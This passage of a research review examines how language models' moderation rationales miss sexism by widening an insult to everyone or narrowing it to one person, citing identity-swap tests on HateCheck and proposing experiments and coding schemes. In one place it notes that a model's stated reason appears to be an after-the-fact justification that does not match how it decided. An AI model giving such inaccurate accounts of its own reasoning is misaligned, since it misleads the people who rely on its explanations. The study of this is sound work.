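- CtxtAware = *A* / (*A* + *F*)

DiffAware works like recall, and CtxtAware like precision. A model with *A* = 600 and *F* = 200 would score 0.60 on DiffAware and 0.75 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores one third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. The researchers also tried four prompts that other teams had designed to reduce bias, such as an instruction to give an unbiased answer without stereotypes. These prompts lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case. A model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation and then, when told to be fair, reply that neither sex was. Here the prompt clearly caused an error that resembles the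 "both sexes" form of dilution.

One benchmark, by Wang and colleagues, uses offensive posts from the same collection that supplied most of SBIC+. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini replace the group in each post with a dominant one, then asked models which version was more harmful. For example, the remark about lowering standards to hire women does more harm than the same remark about men. The answer "both phrases are equally harmful" misses what the remark implies about women. This error is related to dilution but differs from it, because the model compares two sentences without recasting either one. The researchers didn't report results for gender separately from race and other categories, and they accept that some readers will reject the values behind these questions.

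The evidence that training causes the habit is weaker than the evidence that the habit exists. Wang and colleagues compared five models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised both scores. The tuning may have included some pressure towards equal treatment, but its overall effect was the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) state in *DART* that safety training makes models ignore group differences, but one of their own results is hard to reconcile with that claim. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that wrote the anorexia reply, whether answering various questions correctly required recognising differences between groups. It said yes for 88.6% of the questions, although yes was the correct answer for only 50.2%. Among questions where the groups should be treated alike, it was right just 11.3%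 of the time. A model with a simple rule of treating everyone the same should have said no too often instead.

A possible explanation is that models behave differently when considering the principle than when answering the question itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognise relevant differences, but often replace that hard judgement with the easier rule of equal treatment. When first asked whether different treatment was justified, Llama-3-8B answered yes on at least 98.9% of the questions in each of four benchmarks. Yet when models answered the questions directly, their internal activity leaned towards equal treatment on more than 70% of 2,000 questions in six of the seven models examined, including Llama-3-8B.

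This account would fit a model that correctly identifies sexism as concerning women but still writes that men do it too. But Zhang and colleagues' results limit the account. When they inserted either the correct or the wrong answer about whether group differences mattered, the model's decisions hardly changed on the benchmark of offensive posts, the material closest to sexist comments. Their study also doesn't show whether the preference for equal treatment came from fairness training or from the ordinary text that models learn from.

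The equal treatment hypothesis explains more than the other one, since it could account for dilution in English and would naturally produce remarks about both sexes. Its weakness is the link to training.

### An experiment to separate the two causes

Researchers could separate the causes by varying each one independently. They would collect sexist Italian comments in which only an adjective ending shows that the target is a woman. They would then show a model each comment both alone and with a note that it replies to a post about Laura. The name indicates again that the target is a woman, without changing the insult. Writing "this comment is about a woman" would do so too, but it might hint that the test is about the target's sex.

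The team would also train two copies of one model. One copy would get extra examples that reward it for treating groups alike, and the other would get the same number of examples on unrelated topics. Readers who didn't know which copy had written a rationale would then count the diluted ones. The two hypotheses predict different results:

| Model and comment | If only lost gender matters | If only equal-treatment training matters |
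|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copy, adjective ending only | More dilution | Less dilution |
| Ordinary copy, name added | Less dilution | Less dilution |
| Equal-treatment copy, adjective ending only | More dilution | More dilution |
| Equal-treatment copy, name added | Less dilution | More dilution |

If both causes contribute, the equal-treatment copy should dilute most often when the adjective ending is the only clue to the person's gender. In a separate session, the researchers should also ask each copy whether the person in the comment is a man or a woman. A copy that answers "a woman" and still dilutes the comment has identified her gender but failed to use it, much as the Dutch model failed to use "she".

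A simpler version would skip the training and add one of the bias-reducing prompts that Wang and colleagues tested. It would show whether an instruction to be fair increases dilution, but not whether training does. Adding English comments that contain "she" or "her" would help in either version, because lost grammatical gender can't explain dilution in them. If dilution were equally common under every condition, the cause might have little to do with gender or fairness. The model might just be discussing the most conspicuous word in the comment.

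## Why a remark about everyone seems harmless, and when that reading is right

Changing one word turns the insult "Women can't handle pressure" into "People can't handle pressure," a gloomy remark that few readers would report to a moderator. A model that dilutes the insult ends up judging something close to the remark about people.

### What the general version leaves out

The sentence about women doesn't mention men, but there is little reason to single out women unless you think men cope better. The commenter is claiming, roughly, that a larger share of women than men fail under pressure. "People can't handle pressure" implies that both shares are high but leaves open whether they differ. "Men struggle with pressure too" commits the speaker only to the claim that some men fail under pressure, which the original commenter could accept.

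This contrast is part of how researchers define a gender stereotype. The codebook of Samory and colleagues defines stereotypes as properties that supposedly differentiate men from women, and De Grazia and colleagues adopted that definition for their videos. A statement that people in general have some flaw can't be a gender stereotype by this definition, because it describes no difference between the sexes. One of the codebook's examples, "Men are better leaders than women", can't be widened to everyone, because "People are better leaders than people" makes no sense.

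A stereotype also has practical consequences that disappear when the remark covers everyone. Saying that women are too emotional for high office implies that a man should have the job, while saying it of people in general gives no reason to prefer a man. The same goes for rules about how women should behave. Another example in the codebook is a tweet arguing that girls shouldn't be allowed to commentate on football. The general version would ban all human commentators, which is absurd but treats women no worse than men. A reading that makes a remark this pointless is probably not what the speaker meant.

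Finally, most definitions of sexism require a remark to demean someone because of their sex, and a remark whose subject is "people" can't do that. "People are pigs" is as rude as "Women are pigs", but it isn't sexist.

The contrast with men doesn't explain every case. Samory and colleagues gave "women are usually not as tall as men" as an example of a harmless sentence, although it compares the sexes directly. To be sexist, a comparison also has to demean or restrict someone. And some sexist remarks, such as slurs and threats, make no comparison. The argument applies best to stereotypes and rules about behaviour, which were the two most common kinds of sexist content in all three Twitter collections where Samory and colleagues looked for them.

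### Editors remove sexism by changing the target

If widening the target removes the sexism, people who try to make a sexist sentence harmless should often do it. We can check this against an experiment in which Samory and colleagues paid crowdworkers to change sexist messages as little as possible, so that each was no longer sexist but still made sense. For instance, a worker could change "women are usually not as smart as men" to "women are usually as smart as men". The workers produced 2,247 edits of 1,303 messages. Annotators labelled only 2.3% of the edits as still sexist.

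The original study doesn't report how often the workers changed the gender term. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, estimated this by comparing messages with their edited versions and looking up the added and deleted words in a list of gendered words. At least one such word had changed in 79% of the edits. Only 10% added or removed a negation, the kind of change that turns "not as smart" into "as smart". (The sorting was automatic. In a hand check of 100 pairs, which also included edits from two other tasks, it was right for 89.)

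The 79% is an upper limit on widening, because it includes every change to a gendered word. One worker replaced "Females should not commentate on sport" with "AI should not commentate on sport", which changes the target from women to AI rather than to people in general.

Still, widening seems to have been common. Sen and colleagues trained a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, with negative weights counting towards "not sexist". The weight of "people" was −1.97 without the edits in the training data and −3.37 with them, which made it the strongest word on the non-sexist side. "Person", "adults", "kids" and "grownups" also entered the top ten, though none had been in the top twenty without the edits. The most likely explanation is that workers had repeatedly replaced "women" or "girls" with such words.

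Language models make similar edits. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, gave the task to ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) and found that both ChatGPT and the human editors favoured deleting gendered words. ChatGPT changed "Women have more intuition than men" to "People have different levels of intuition regardless of gender". It also rewrote a complaint about female engineering teachers to say that the speaker had no "preference for female or male" ones. Both rewrites closely resemble a diluted rationale.

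Two of the researchers read 100 of ChatGPT's edits and judged that 14 had failed to remove the sexism. Across the three tools they tested, 57% of edits failed, so the other two must have averaged nearly 80%. One of them, the smaller model Flan-T5, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women". The researchers considered this a trivial change that left the sentence sexist. It reverses the comparison but still assigns men and women different characters.

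One example in the task's instructions is a message that calls it weird "when girls have ugly handwriting or when boys have good writing". The instructions advise against changing this to a complaint about people with ugly handwriting, because that alters more words than necessary. They don't suggest that any sexism remains in the rewrite.

Replacing "women" with "people" can therefore change the correct label. A model that dilutes a comment makes this edit in its rationale and then judges the edited text. The crowdworkers made such edits because they were asked to remove the sexism, whereas the model was asked to find it. These studies help explain why dilution produces a wrong verdict, but none of them looked at rationales, so they can't show how often models dilute comments.

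### A true statement that answers another question

The general statement in a diluted rationale is usually true, as in the anorexia and parking examples. The trouble is that nobody asked.

Philosophers of language have studied this kind of shift in human arguments. *The "All Lives Matter" response* (Keiser, 2021) uses a theory in which each part of a conversation addresses a "question under discussion", and listeners interpret what they hear in light of it. In one experiment Keiser describes, people who heard that "some pizzas were delivered" inferred that others hadn't arrived if the question was whether all the pizzas had come, but not if it was whether any had.

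Keiser applies this to the slogan "Black lives matter". Protesters were answering the question "Do Black lives matter?", and the slogan is a complete answer. "All lives matter" works as a correction only if the question was "Which lives matter?", because naming one group might then suggest that the others don't count. People who respond with "All lives matter" have changed the question, and so they attribute to the protesters a claim they never made.

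A model that assesses a comment also has a question to answer, such as "Does this comment demean a woman because of her sex?" The statement "Anorexia affects both men and women" is about who gets anorexia and fits either answer, so it can't help the model decide. In this respect it is less relevant than "All lives matter", which at least implies that Black lives do. The comparison is limited, though, because Keiser is describing how people resist a political movement, and a model could change the question without any such aim.

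If people commonly insult men over the same trait in the same words, that is some evidence that the insult isn't about sex. Better evidence would be that this commenter insults men in the same way. But the mere fact that men can have the trait is hardly evidence.

American employment law offers a sound version of the "both sexes" argument. In 2000, a federal appeals court dismissed the sexual harassment claims of a married couple who worked for Indiana's transport department and alleged that the same supervisor had pressed each of them for sex. The court reasoned that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination, and a supervisor who treats men and women equally badly doesn't discriminate between them. A concurring judge noted a possible exception for a harasser who targets both sexes but treats one in such a sex-specific and derogatory way that it reveals hostility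 towards that sex.

Whatever one thinks of that rule, the court relied on a specific allegation about how this supervisor had treated a particular man. By contrast, a diluted rationale excuses a commenter because of what men in general do or suffer, without any sign that the commenter would have said the same to a man.

### When the general reading is right

Many insults to women have nothing to do with their sex, and a model that called them all sexist would overcount sexism. When Sen and colleagues asked models to label sexism in 2023, their instructions included a crude message telling someone called Jane that she was "so stupid" as an example of non-sexist text. Jane is probably a woman, but nothing indicates that the writer is hostile to her for that reason. The instructions class a message calling someone a "stupid bitch" as sexist because it uses a gendered slur.

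Human annotators also mistake general insults for sexist ones. Samory and colleagues relabelled 678 tweets that earlier researchers had marked as sexist, and found that only 278 were. Some of the rest were attacks on a woman called Kat who appeared on television, including one whose writer hoped a bus would hit her and then reverse over her. The tweet is vicious, but a viewer could have written it about a man on the same programme, so a model would be right to describe it as an outburst against a disliked television personality.

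Looking for words such as "women" and "girl" doesn't solve the problem. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022), Sen, Samory and colleagues trained versions of BERT to detect sexism, with and without the crowdworkers' edits, and tested them on tweets that contained gendered words. The edits reduced the share of sexist tweets that the model missed from 64% to 33%, but raised the share of harmless tweets that it flagged from 16% to 37%. Because so many edits had removed a gendered word, the model had apparently learned to treat the word as a sign of sexism. On HateCheck's sentences about women, false alarms were most common when the model had trained only on edits that changed a gendered word. As Sen and colleagues point out, people also use these words to describe sexism they have experienced.

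Gendered slurs are harder to classify because some people use them for anyone. A driver might shout "bitch" at whoever ran a red light. *BeyondGender* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of English and Chinese comments, labels such uses as non-sexist when the slur concerns an event or misconduct not directly related to gender. The paper criticises earlier datasets, including EDOS, for counting them as sexism. No model can match both datasets' labels on these remarks, and the rationale "the speaker is angry about the driving" could be correct under one and wrong under the other.

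Even with a single definition, people often disagree. Guo and colleagues found that the three EDOS annotators had split over 61.7% of the 596 comments about gender stereotypes and supposedly fixed differences between the sexes. Three people labelling comments by coin toss would split 75% of the time. The casual slurs, which Luo and colleagues exclude, caused the least disagreement of any implicit category, at 30.5%. All of these comments ended up with the label "sexist", but at least one trained annotator would have agreed with a model that answered "not sexist" on many of the stereotypes.

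An annotator may decide that a comment about women is a joke, or a fair observation, without believing that it is also about men. A model's verdict that the comment isn't sexist can therefore be defensible, even when its rationale is wrong because it treats the comment as a remark about everyone.

A remark can also be sexist precisely because it concerns both sexes. The handwriting message, for example, mocks girls for being untidy and boys for being neat. Luo and colleagues allow for this by letting annotators mark a sexist comment's target as men, women or both. Annotators chose "both" for only 58 of the 7,745 sexist comments, mostly because few comments treat the sexes symmetrically. Still, knowing that a comment is about both men and women isn't enough to tell whether it is sexist.

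A sexist insult aimed at a man can still be misogynistic. In the English test set of Luo and colleagues, 47% of the sexist comments directed at men were misogynistic. Their guidelines count contempt for feminine qualities in men as misogyny, so telling a boy that he throws like a girl would qualify, because it insults him by implying that girls throw badly.

### A test for generalising a remark

These cases suggest that before treating a remark as one about people in general, a moderator or a model could check whether the wording, the stereotype or the context depends on the target being a woman.

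The wording of a remark depends on the target being a woman if it contains a gendered insult or refers to her sex or to a role such as wife or mother. Feminine grammar alone doesn't count, because an Italian writer would automatically use masculine endings for a man. The stereotype depends on her sex if a reader needs some belief about women to see the point of the remark. The context depends on her sex if the story or the earlier comments make it the issue, as when a thread is about whether women should referee football.

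If the answer to any of the three questions is yes, the general version leaves out something the remark relies on, and the model should judge it as a remark about a woman or women. Otherwise, the general reading is fair and the remark is probably just rude. Luo and colleagues similarly count a comment about one person as sexist if it could be generalised to that person's gender. Their example is "You should do all the heavy lifting since you are a man".

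| Remark | Wording | Stereotype | Context | Is the general reading right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane is "so stupid" | No | No | Unknown | Yes, unless the context shows otherwise |
| A bus should hit Kat | No | No | No sign of it | Yes |
| "Typical. Her husband should have parked it for her." | Yes, "husband" | Yes, that women park badly | Not needed | No |
| Girls with ugly handwriting and boys with good handwriting are weird | Yes | Yes, one about each sex | Not needed | No |
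| "Today you are happy anorexic liar" | Only through grammar | Possibly, that a woman's body is open to judgement | Unknown | Unclear |

The test determines only whether a model may generalise a remark, not whether the remark is sexist. For example, "Women are usually not as tall as men" depends on the word "women", but it is harmless.

The main practical difficulty is missing context, since models often see a comment without the post it answers. Samory and colleagues gave their annotators the option "Maybe sexist: can't tell without context", and models should have it too. That answer may fit the anorexia comment. To judge whether the comment is sexist, a reader would want to know what the woman had done, what the other commenters were saying about her, and whether the writer was attacking her for not looking the way a woman is supposed to look.

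## A controlled test that changes only the group named

A single comment rarely shows whether a model was wrong to read an insult as a remark about everyone, because that reading is sometimes right. An identity swap gives clearer evidence by changing only the group named in a sentence and comparing the model's answers. If a model flags a sentence about Muslims but not the same sentence about women, the rest of the wording can't explain the difference.

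In September 2026, Wang and Song ran this test on four models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Two of them missed hate against women clearly more often than identical hate against other groups, and their rationales often described the sentences about women as personal. This error is individualisation, which is similar to dilution but distinct from it.

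### Identical sentences about seven groups

HateCheck suits an identity swap because Röttger and colleagues built most of it from templates, which are sentences with a gap for the group. They filled 421 of these templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. This makes 2,947 sentences. Men aren't among the groups, so the test can't compare hate against women with hate against men.

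Wang and Song first measured each model's balanced accuracy on all of HateCheck. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences a model flags and the share of harmless sentences it leaves unflagged. All four models scored between 0.953 and 0.966, which would satisfy most researchers looking for an automatic labeller.

A score like that can hide a serious problem with one group. Hy4 missed 32 of HateCheck's 373 hateful sentences about women, or 8.6%. But those 32 make up 1.2% of all the hateful sentences, so catching them all would have raised Hy4's balanced accuracy only from 0.959 to about 0.965.

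### Measuring excess error

Raw error rates for each group would be misleading, because HateCheck doesn't contain the same sentences about every group. GLM, for example, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false alarms about Black people were sentences with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups.

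Wang and Song therefore kept to the 421 shared templates and calculated an excess error for each group *g*:

Δ(*g*) = (1/*N*) × Σₜ [ *e*(*t*, *g*) − (1/6) × Σₕ *e*(*t*, *h*) ]

*N* is the number of templates, and *e*(*t*, *g*) is 1 if the model gets template *t* wrong for group *g* and 0 otherwise. The second sum runs over the other six groups, *h*. The result is an excess false-negative rate on hateful templates and an excess false-positive rate on harmless ones.

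Suppose a model misses the version of a hateful template that names women but catches the six versions that name other groups. The template contributes 1 − 0/6 = 1 for women and 0 − 1/6, or about −0.17, for each of the other groups. If the model misses all seven versions, the template contributes 1 − 6/6 = 0 for every group, so a template that is equally hard for all groups doesn't affect the result.

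Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 shared hateful sentences about women, or 9.2%. Its excess rate was 8.3 percentage points, which implies that it missed about 0.9% of the same sentences about other groups. That is roughly 18 sentences out of 1,950, and 15 of them were about immigrants. (A caption in the paper's appendix gives the number of hateful templates as 96, but that is the number of harmless ones. Thirty misses out of 96 would be a rate of 31%.)

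| Model | Hateful sentences about women missed, of 325 | Excess false-negative rate for women, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 30 | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 16 | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

The gap is clear for Hy4 and DeepSeek. GLM's gap is based on six sentences, and MiniMax may have no gap, since its interval includes zero. Immigrants were the only other group with a clear excess, at 2.9 points for Hy4.

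Many of the sentences that Hy4 missed were blunt, such as "Women are just so sickening." Of the 32 sentences it missed, eight expressed strong dislike outright and nine were misspelled versions of hateful sentences. These misses are not all separate failures, because when Hy4 got a sentence wrong, it tended to get the misspelled copy wrong too (correlation 0.55). The intervals are calculated as if each template were independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow, but Hy4's is far enough from zero that this hardly matters.

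### The reasons that went with the verdicts

Wang and Song then compared rationales within each template. When a model had missed the sentence about women but caught other versions, they searched its reasons for two sets of word patterns. The first covered references to protected status, such as "protected group", "as a group" or "based on" followed by a characteristic like religion. The second covered two excuses, either denying that the sentence targeted a group or describing it as personal, with phrases such as "personal dislike" or "toward a specific individual".

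A template showed a contrast if the model made one of these excuses for the sentence about women but cited protected status when it correctly flagged a version about another group. This happened in 22 of the 30 templates Hy4 missed, 9 of DeepSeek's 16, 4 of GLM's 6 and neither of MiniMax's 2. The excuses appeared in at most 7% of the correct answers about other groups.

One template reads "I really can't stand [group] like you." When the group was women, Hy4 labelled the sentence not hateful because it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender" without dehumanising anyone or calling for violence. When the group was trans people, Hy4 described "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group" and labelled the sentence hate speech. Both versions address one person as "you". Hy4 required dehumanisation or a call for violence only in the version about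 women, even though it described the dislike as based on gender.

The counts exaggerate the contrast. They compare reasons for a "non-hateful" verdict with reasons for a "hateful" one, and a model that has just called a sentence non-hateful is likely to add that it targets no protected group, whichever group the sentence names. It would be fairer to compare misses about women with misses about another group. Only Hy4's 15 misses about immigrants allow this. The excuses appeared in 9 of them, or 60%, against 73% for women, but the numbers are too small to tell the two rates apart. The excuses do differ in content. For instance, Hy4 treated "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as legitimate comment on immigration policy, not as a private grudge.

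Sentences that insult an individual without naming any group are better evidence of a double standard. HateCheck labels "You are human garbage" and "She should be killed" as non-hateful because neither attacks a protected group. All four models called both hateful. But GLM called "I really am just going to murder that woman" non-hateful, describing it as an exaggerated expression of frustration with an individual. If a threat is non-hateful because it targets one person, GLM should have given "She should be killed" the same label.

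GLM's stated reason therefore doesn't look like a rule that it follows. It may be a justification added afterwards, as in the anorexia reply, since the prompt asked for the label before the reason. (The models may also have reasoned privately before answering, because Wang and Song left that to each model's default settings.)

Some of the misses may have a more innocent explanation. "Woman" is an everyday word for an adult, so "that woman" can just identify someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to the person being trans. A reader could reasonably take the threat to murder "that woman" as a threat against one person, whose sex is irrelevant. Sentences about "that man" would help to settle this, but HateCheck has none. The explanation also doesn't account for "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

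### How individualisation differs from dilution

Dilution widens the target of an insult to everyone, unlike individualisation, which narrows it to one person. A model that individualised "I can't stand women like you" would write that the speaker dislikes this particular person, and a model that diluted it might write that everybody finds some people hard to stand. Both rationales leave out women as a group, so neither describes anything sexist.

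The study therefore supports part of the account of dilution. It shows that a model can recognise an attack on a group, then fail to recognise one when the same sentence names women. It doesn't show how often models dilute insults, because the word patterns didn't include "both sexes", "everyone" or "men and women". Some of Hy4's 22 contrasts could contain dilution, since a rationale that moved from "men and women alike" to "so it does not target a protected group" would have counted as a denial. The eight missed templates in which the patterns found no contrast could also contain it. However, none of the rationales that Wang and Song print dilutes the insult.

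The sentences themselves may favour individualisation. To dilute an insult, a model needs a trait that it can attribute to men too, such as bad parking or trouble with pressure. "I have so much disdain for these women" states only the speaker's feeling, and the obvious way to excuse a feeling is to call it personal. DeepSeek described this sentence as "personal disdain" and identified no protected characteristic in the target. The same model might still dilute a stereotype, which an identity swap could test with sentences that state a trait.

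### Telling the models that sex is protected

The models might have missed hate against women because the original prompt didn't define hate speech or say that it includes attacks based on sex. To check this, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, and reran all 2,947 sentences.

With the definition, the excess false-negative rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. GLM's rate barely changed, from 1.6 to 1.5. Wang and Song conclude that the definition leaves the gap intact. That is a little too strong for DeepSeek, because the experiment was too small to tell whether the definition helped it. DeepSeek's missed sentences about women fell from 16 to 9, and the 95% interval for the change in the gap runs from a drop of 4.1 points, which would nearly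 close it, to a rise of 0.5.

Hy4's real improvement was even smaller than the fall in its excess error for women. It missed 27 sentences about women with the definition and 30 without it, which accounts for only about 0.9 points of the fall. Most of the rest came from Hy4 getting worse at recognising hate against immigrants, which raised the average error for the other six groups and so reduced the excess for women. Anyone who uses excess error to judge a fix should also report the number of misses, because a model can reduce its excess error by failing other groups more often.

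HateCheck's definition lists national or ethnic origin but doesn't mention immigrants, although the dataset counts hate against them as hate speech. With the definition in its prompt, Hy4 missed 13 sentences about immigrants that it had previously caught. Its stated reason was that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition". Its excess false-negative rate for immigrants rose significantly, from 2.9 to 6.7 points. So Hy4 did use the definition and applied the omission of immigrants strictly, but the mention of sex made little difference.

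The remaining rationales suggest why. The contrast with other groups persisted in 20 of Hy4's 27 misses and 8 of DeepSeek's 9. DeepSeek now excused the threat to murder "that woman" because it "does not target her for being a member of a protected group", a phrase adapted from the definition. This answer treats women as a protected group but does not treat the threat as an attack on her as a woman, and a list of protected characteristics can't settle whether it is one. Wang and Song similarly conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but tend to classify hostility to women as a matter between individuals.

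### Results from other models

These findings come from four models and one set of short English test sentences, written from templates that leave out the irony, context and stereotypes of real comments. The rationales were also coded automatically, so one that mentioned "an individual" in passing would have counted as an excuse.

Röttger and colleagues reported a much larger gap between groups when they introduced HateCheck. A version of BERT they had trained on labelled tweets classified only 34.9% of the template sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. A second version, trained on different tweets, classified 52.3% correctly for women but only 37.1% for disabled people. The two versions had the same design, so the difference probably came from the training data. Google's Perspective, a commercial tool, was about 80% accurate for every group.

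GPT-3.5 showed a similar weakness in a 2023 test reported in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland, 2024). Sentences about women made up 47.6% of the hateful sentences it missed. The paper calls this an error rate, but the figures for the seven groups add up to about 100%, so it must be a share of the errors. The percentages are consistent with a total of 63 misses, 30 of them about women. The other two models tested, Llama 2 and Falcon, didn't fail disproportionately on women.

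*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. Each model was worst at telling hateful from harmless text when the group named was either women or Black people. Scores for the four hardest groups were close, though, so their exact order means little.

Not every system has this weakness, which Wang and Song call structural because it has persisted from BERT to current models. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation service on HateCheck, using only its hate categories. It caught all 2,563 hateful sentences, including every one about women, and wrongly flagged only 23 of the 1,165 harmless ones. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services on other datasets in 2024 and found that the services moderated content about women more accurately than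 content about any other group. But the comments about each group were different, so those about women may just have been easier to moderate.

The largest test that swaps the group named also shows little sign of a general gap in how models score sexist hate. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, put 125 groups into the same hateful sentences and had seven systems score them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a scale from 0 to 1, hate against gender groups averaged 0.769. Of the 12 categories, only sexual orientation and race scored higher. The gender figure averages nine terms, so it could miss a weakness that affects only women.

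The results suggest that only some models miss hate against women, and that each model needs its own test. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Two tasks in which men fare worse

In two other studies from 2026 that swapped the sexes in different tasks, the disadvantage fell mostly on men, so this test doesn't show that language models are generally biased against women.

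In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) took 475 posts from a relationship advice forum on Reddit. They made a version of each post for every combination of male and female victim and partner, then asked four models whether each version described partner violence. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

| Model | Woman abused by a man | Man abused by a woman | Man abused by a man |
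|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 16.2% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 36.3% |

All four models recognised violence less often when a woman abused a man than when a man abused a woman, although the difference was under one percentage point for Gemini and Llama. Llama showed a larger difference in how often it identified the partner's intent to exert power and control, which it did in 31.9% of posts about a man abusing a woman and 21.7% of posts with the roles reversed.

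Prama and colleagues describe the pattern as a double standard that affects male victims in relationships with women. The last column of the table suggests that the abuser's sex matters more than the victim's, since when the abuser was a man, the models recognised violence against men at least as readily as violence against women. Gemini's figures in that column may be unreliable, because its results for two men and for two women are identical on all ten measures, which looks like a copying error. The posts had no expert labels, so a lower recognition rate isn't necessarily less accurate.

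The second study, *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026), looked at how models respond to people who admit to behaving badly. Each of its 1,298 scenarios had two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". In one scenario, the speaker has diverted money meant for winter supplies at a beekeeping project run with a partner, and asks whether this was reasonable. Across ten models, men received the full blame about 23 percentage points more often than women in conflicts between partners, and about 6 points more often in public disputes. Women received more sympathy and more explanation of their behaviour.

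An AI model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored these replies and could have introduced its own bias. But when Si and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4, the two sets of scores showed a gap in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Gemini-3-Pro's judgement about full blame also matched the majority of three human readers in 78% of a sample of 200 pairs.

The 23-point gap may partly reflect the models' reaction to a woman being harmed, as well as harshness towards men. In the scenarios about couples, changing the speaker from a man to a woman also changed the wronged partner from a girlfriend to a boyfriend. In the public disputes, only the speaker's sex changed, and the gap was about a quarter as large.

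## How to measure dilution and test whether it causes the error

No published score for dilution seems to exist. Wang and Song's word patterns come closest, but they detect individualisation instead. Researchers could build a dilution measure from existing methods for coding explanations. Showing that dilution causes wrong verdicts is harder than counting diluted rationales, because a model's written reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

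### Choosing the comments

Most of the comments should have the gold label "sexist". Stereotypes such as "Women can't handle pressure" are especially useful because they state a trait that a model can apply to everyone. The set should include both explicit and implicit comments, labelled as such, because implicit comments are harder to judge, which can distort the results.

The rest should be rude comments that aren't sexist, like the tweet hoping that a bus would hit Kat. The general reading is right for these, so they show whether a model widens selectively. If a model widens 15% of the sexist comments and 60% of the rude ones, it can tell the two apart to some extent. If it widens 15% of both, its remarks about everyone have little to do with the comment.

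The prompt should ask for the reasons before the verdict. Researchers should count refusals and answers without a rationale separately, because both made the 2024 study's recall figures hard to interpret.

### Coding the target of each rationale

Two people then read each rationale and record whom it treats as the target. The table gives invented rationales for the comment "She cried in the meeting. Women can't handle pressure."

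| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Kept | "The comment presents women as too weak for a demanding job." |
| Widened to both sexes | "Men and women alike struggle with pressure." |
| Widened to all people | "Everyone finds pressure hard sometimes." |
| Narrowed to one person | "The writer dislikes this minister." |
| Absent | "The comment discusses stress at work." |

Both "widened" codes count as dilution, and "narrowed" counts as individualisation. "Absent" is for rationales that leave out the woman without mentioning anyone else instead.

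Many rationales mention more than one target, so a sensible rule is to code the one the model is discussing when it reaches its verdict. Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, asked several models about subtle sexism. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote that "hysterical" generally describes someone who is extremely emotional, which could be anyone. It then explained that the word comes from the Greek for uterus and that using it to belittle women's emotions can be sexist. Someone who coded only the opening would call this dilution, but the model had returned to women before it concluded that the answer depended on context.

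A rationale can also mention both sexes without extending the insult to everyone. One participant in the same study called a scenario sexist because it assumed that men have no sexual self-control and that women must behave a certain way to avoid danger. That answer identifies a separate belief about each sex, so the "both sexes" code should apply only when a rationale attributes the same trait to men and women.

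The coders shouldn't see the model's verdict, because someone who knows that the model missed a comment may look harder for a reason. In the parking example, this means hiding the final sentence, which gives the verdict.

Aoyagui and colleagues checked agreement between two coders, who trained together on a quarter of the answers, coded another quarter separately, and then split the remaining half. The coders agreed about whose point of view an answer considered for 78% of the human answers and for 87% to 98% of the answers from each model.

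Raw agreement like this can flatter a rare code. Suppose two coders each mark 30 of 200 rationales as widened, and 24 of these are the same ones. They agree on those 24 and on the 164 that neither marked, which makes 188 out of 200, or 94%. But two people who picked 30 rationales at random would agree about 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.76

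That is still good agreement, but it is less impressive than 94%.

People can code a few hundred rationales this way, but not tens of thousands. Searching for key phrases is a poor substitute, as Jia and Mu (2026) found in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* when they studied how models react to errors in their own reasoning. They first treated words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs that a model had corrected itself. This rule settled only 59% of cases, and it sometimes misclassified a case because of words in text the researchers had inserted. They then used a language model as the coder and had two people check 500 of its decisions. The model matched their consensus in 96% of cases when there were two categories, but in only 76% when there were three.

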